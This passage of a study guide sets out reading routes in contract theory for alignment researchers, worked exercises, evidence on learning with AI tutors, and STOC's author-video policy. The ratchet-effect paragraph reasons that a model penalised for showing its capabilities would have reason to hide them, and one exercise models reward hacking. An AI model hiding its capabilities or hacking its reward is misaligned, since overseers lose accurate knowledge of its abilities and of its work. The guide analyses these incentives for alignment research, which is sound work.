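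### A route of about 120 hours, for writing them

The longer route starts with the same 30 hours and adds 90 more.

| Block | Reading | Exercise | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, chapters 7 to 9 | Find the mixed equilibrium of the solver and the auditor | 15 |
| Hidden action | Salanié, chapter 5, then Bolton and Dewatripont, chapter 4 | The chapter 4 questions that the solutions manual answers | 15 |
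| Hidden information | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 2.11.2, 2.12.1 and 3.7, and Appendix 2.1 | Repeat the two-type problem with a continuum of costs | 12 |
| Unmeasured and unverifiable work | Bolton and Dewatripont, sections 6.2 and 11.1, then Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 6.1 to 6.4 and 6.7 | Design a message game whose only equilibrium is truthful | 13 |
| Truthful mechanisms | Börgers, chapters 4 and 8 | The exercises at the ends of both chapters | 15 |
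| Robust and learned contracts | *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, sections 3 and 5, then chapters 4 and 7 of the 2024 monograph by Dütting and colleagues | Code a learner that tests a grid of shares | 10 |
| One branch | Oversight, elicitation or multi-agent systems | Set up and solve a small new model | 10 |

At the reading group's pace of eight hours a week, the short route takes about four weeks and the longer one about fifteen. The longer route's total of about 120 hours is a little over half of the 225 that the University of Bonn allows. It needs less time partly because a machine learning researcher already knows the optimisation. It also leaves out material, mainly general proofs, so a first paper will still benefit from an economist's review.

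The last block depends on the reader's research:

- For oversight, the next reading is Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 8, on teams and collusion, followed by the articles on hierarchies in Martimort and Rey's syllabus and then by *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*.
- For elicitation, meaning how to get honest answers out of a system, readers can start with the first three sections of Oesterheld and Conitzer and with Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 5. UK AISI also lists three classic articles, which differ in what the sender can do. In Crawford and Sobel (1982) the sender's messages are free and nobody can check them, in Milgrom (1981) the sender can prove what it knows, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) it commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal.
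- For multi-agent systems, Börgers's chapters 7 and 10 give the theory, and Feldman covers teams. UK AISI recommends Hammond and colleagues (2025), who classify the risks from many interacting AI systems, including collusion and hidden messages.

Three topics can wait: repeated contracts (chapters 9 and 10 of Bolton and Dewatripont), revenue-maximising auctions (much of Börgers's chapter 3) and the financial applications throughout Bolton and Dewatripont.

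Repeated contracts are the first of these topics to return to. An agent that reveals a low cost this year may face tougher terms next year, which gives it a reason to hide the low cost now. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A model that loses freedom each time it honestly displays its capabilities would have a similar reason to hide them. Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 9 covers the theory.

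### Three tests of fluency

The first test is to write code that takes the costs, rewards and probabilities of the three-action example and solves one linear program per action. It should reproduce the earlier results, including a profit of 3.5 from the best contract and 3 from the best linear contract.

Getting these numbers proves only that the code works. To test understanding, the reader should predict what three changes will do before running them:

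1. Lower the chance that careful work produces a 7 from 5/6 to 0.82. The payment rises to 3.125, because careful work now adds only 0.32 to the chance of a 7. The profit falls to 3.36.
2. Add an action that costs 2.4 and always shows a 7. The program for careful work no longer has a solution, as in the earlier example of the rigged test.
3. Go back to the original three actions and let payments go negative. The solver reports that the problem is unbounded, since the principal can now charge the agent any amount it likes. Once the reader adds a participation constraint, the average payment is 2 and the profit is 4.

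The third change reveals many errors, because a reader who copied the program without asking why it has no participation constraint will not know what to add.

In the second test, the reader derives a two-type contract without notes, at least a week after closing the book, using new numbers so that they can't recite the book's example. Suppose the principal values q units at 12q − q²/2, and the agent's cost per unit is 2 with probability 1/3 and 5 otherwise. With full information, the principal orders 10 units from the low-cost agent and 7 from the high-cost one.

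When only the agent knows its cost, each unit in the high-cost contract adds 3 to the low-cost agent's rent. There is one low-cost agent for every two high-cost ones, so the principal treats the high cost as 5 + 3/2 = 6.5 and orders 5.5 units instead of 7. The menu is 10 units for 36.5 or 5.5 units for 27.5, and the low-cost agent earns a rent of 16.5 from either. A good follow-up is to find the share of low-cost agents above which the principal stops hiring high-cost ones. (The answer is 70%.)

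The third test is the hardest and the most useful. The reader takes an alignment paper from 2026, finds the assumption that drives its main result, changes that assumption and solves the model again. The earlier example from *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, where the designer wants the action θ and the agent prefers θ + b, is small enough to start with. If the reward falls by k for each unit increase in the action a, the agent maximises

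−(a − θ − b)² − ka,

so it chooses a = θ + b − k/2. If the designer knows that b is 2, it sets k to 4 and loses nothing.

The result depends on the assumption that rewards add nothing to the designer's loss. Suppose instead that strong rewards lead to reward hacking, which adds k²/4 to that loss. The designer now minimises (2 − k/2)² + k²/4, which gives k = 2. The action ends up 1 too high and the total loss is 2. Without any reward the loss would be 4, so even a designer who knows the bias exactly can remove only half of it. Interpretability research is therefore worth less than in the original model.

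A harder exercise addresses UK AISI's question about Carroll's theorem and severe harm. Suppose the principal knows of only one action, careful work, which has an average reward of 6 and a cost of 2. Suppose also that some unknown action could cause harm of up to H.

If the harm never shows up in the measured reward, no payment can depend on it and every contract's guarantee falls by H. The best share stays at 58%, but the principal should delegate only if H is below 1.07. If the harm does show up, so that the measured reward can fall as low as −H, the principal can do better by paying a share of the reward plus H. The agent then gets nothing after the worst outcome and something for avoiding it. The best guarantee becomes

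(√(6 + H) − √2)² − H,

which stays positive until H reaches 2. When H is 1, measuring the harm raises the guarantee from 0.07 to 0.52. Better measurement therefore helps with small harms. For severe ones, no contract in this model makes it worthwhile to delegate careful work, and the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

### How to study, with and without an AI tutor

Psychologists have good evidence that self-testing helps people remember what they study. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, one group of students studied a short passage in four sessions, and another studied it in one session and then tried to recall it in three. The first group remembered more after five minutes (83% against 71%), but the second remembered more after a week (61% against 40%). Rereading a chapter on screening will probably feel more productive than it is.

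Worked examples help at the start. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied worked solutions alongside practice problems later solved similar problems faster than students who only practised. The benefit tends to fade as a learner becomes more skilled. For proofs, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) cites research that supports explaining to oneself why each step follows from the last. A sensible approach is to follow one solved model line by line, explaining why each constraint binds or does not, then solve the next one from scratch.

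Most readers will have an AI model open while they study, and several recent trials have tested how this affects learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied pupils at a Turkish high school. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied adults recruited online, and Chen and colleagues studied a university course in discrete mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two more trials, one by Shen and Tamkin and one by Contractor and Reyes. All five trials randomly assigned access to AI and later tested participants without it.

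| Trial | Learners and subject | Help from AI | Result without AI, against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils, mathematics | Ordinary chat with GPT-4 | 17% worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same trial | A tutor that gave hints | No different |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers, a new programming library | A coding assistant | 17% worse |
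| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | Chat with GPT-5 | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | 148 undergraduates, proofs | A chatbot and feedback on written proofs | No detectable difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | An assistant | Better by 0.27 standard deviations |

A learner who judges progress by the number of exercises finished with AI help will badly overestimate it, as the high school trial shows. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary chat solved 48% more practice problems than pupils with only their books, and those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more. Neither group then did better on the test than the pupils with only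 their books.

The trial of software developers is the closest to a machine learning researcher's situation, though it was small. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who used AI did not finish significantly faster, and that those who handed their work over to the model learned the least.

Liu and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on asking for answers. In their second experiment, participants did eleven fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, then lost it without warning for the last three. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation may explain part of the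 gap.

These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, paid participants the same for right and wrong answers, and tested them immediately afterwards. The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% of problems solved against 74%. That result is less reliable because the experiment excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the assistant helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

For someone learning proofs, the university trial is more informative. Students got access to the AI tools at different times, and those with early access scored 2.7 points higher on homework but no better in exams. The chatbot withheld direct answers in all 80 sessions the researchers checked, yet students who used it more did worse in the next exam, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier results. Use of the other tool, which commented only on proofs students had already written, was not associated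 with worse exam results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that struggling students may simply have used the chatbot more.

AI help can also improve learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) pools 37 studies of mathematics learning with 6,061 participants and is updated every two months. The November 2026 version puts the average benefit of generative AI at about half a standard deviation. The benefit was larger when AI supplemented a teacher, and smaller for people who studied individually than for those in groups or with a tutor, so someone who works through Laffont and Martimort alone should expect less. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes two successful trials of AI in live chat tutoring.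 In one, with 165 teenagers, a human tutor approved or edited every AI response.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) concludes from the human studies that LLM tutors can teach under certain conditions. It is less certain which conditions matter most, because the studies differ in task, comparison and timing, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, and most of the evidence on how people used the tools is not randomised. None of the trials above taught economics to researchers.

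Still, the evidence is consistent enough to support a few study habits. A reader should write out an attempt before asking a model anything, then ask it to find the first wrong step rather than give a solution. It is better to ask why a constraint binds than to ask for the algebra. The reader should take the three fluency tests without the assistant, and should also look for a study partner, since the pooled results favour learning with other people.

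AI models are especially useful for checking suspected misprints, such as those in Laffont and Martimort's draft, because readers learn nothing from puzzling longer over a misprint.

### What understanding is for when models write proofs

An AI model can do every exercise in these routes, which raises doubts about whether a researcher needs to. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to take a position on this. They require every submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, they do so because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

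The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to appear and present. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, and they may also use AI to check correctness and earlier work. STOC describes the rules as experiments, so they are evidence of what one research community values, not proof that understanding leads to better papers.

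The case for understanding is perhaps stronger in contract theory than in pure mathematics. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot determine from the proof whether those assumptions describe a trained AI system. For example, a developer who relied on Wang and Huang's theorem about reward hacking without asking how far rewarded habits spread in a real model could misjudge both the size of the problem and the remedy.

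Understanding also helps a researcher choose what to ask a model to prove. In the exercise on harm, a model can do the algebra in seconds. The useful step was separating harm the developer can measure from harm it cannot, because the two cases lead to different contracts and different limits on delegation.

A good final exercise for the longer route is to record a 20-minute talk on the small model from the last block, following STOC's instructions. The talk should cover the problem, why the result is interesting, the main idea of the proof and the hardest step. The best audience is an economist, who will ask about the constraints, and an alignment researcher, who will ask whether any real system satisfies them.
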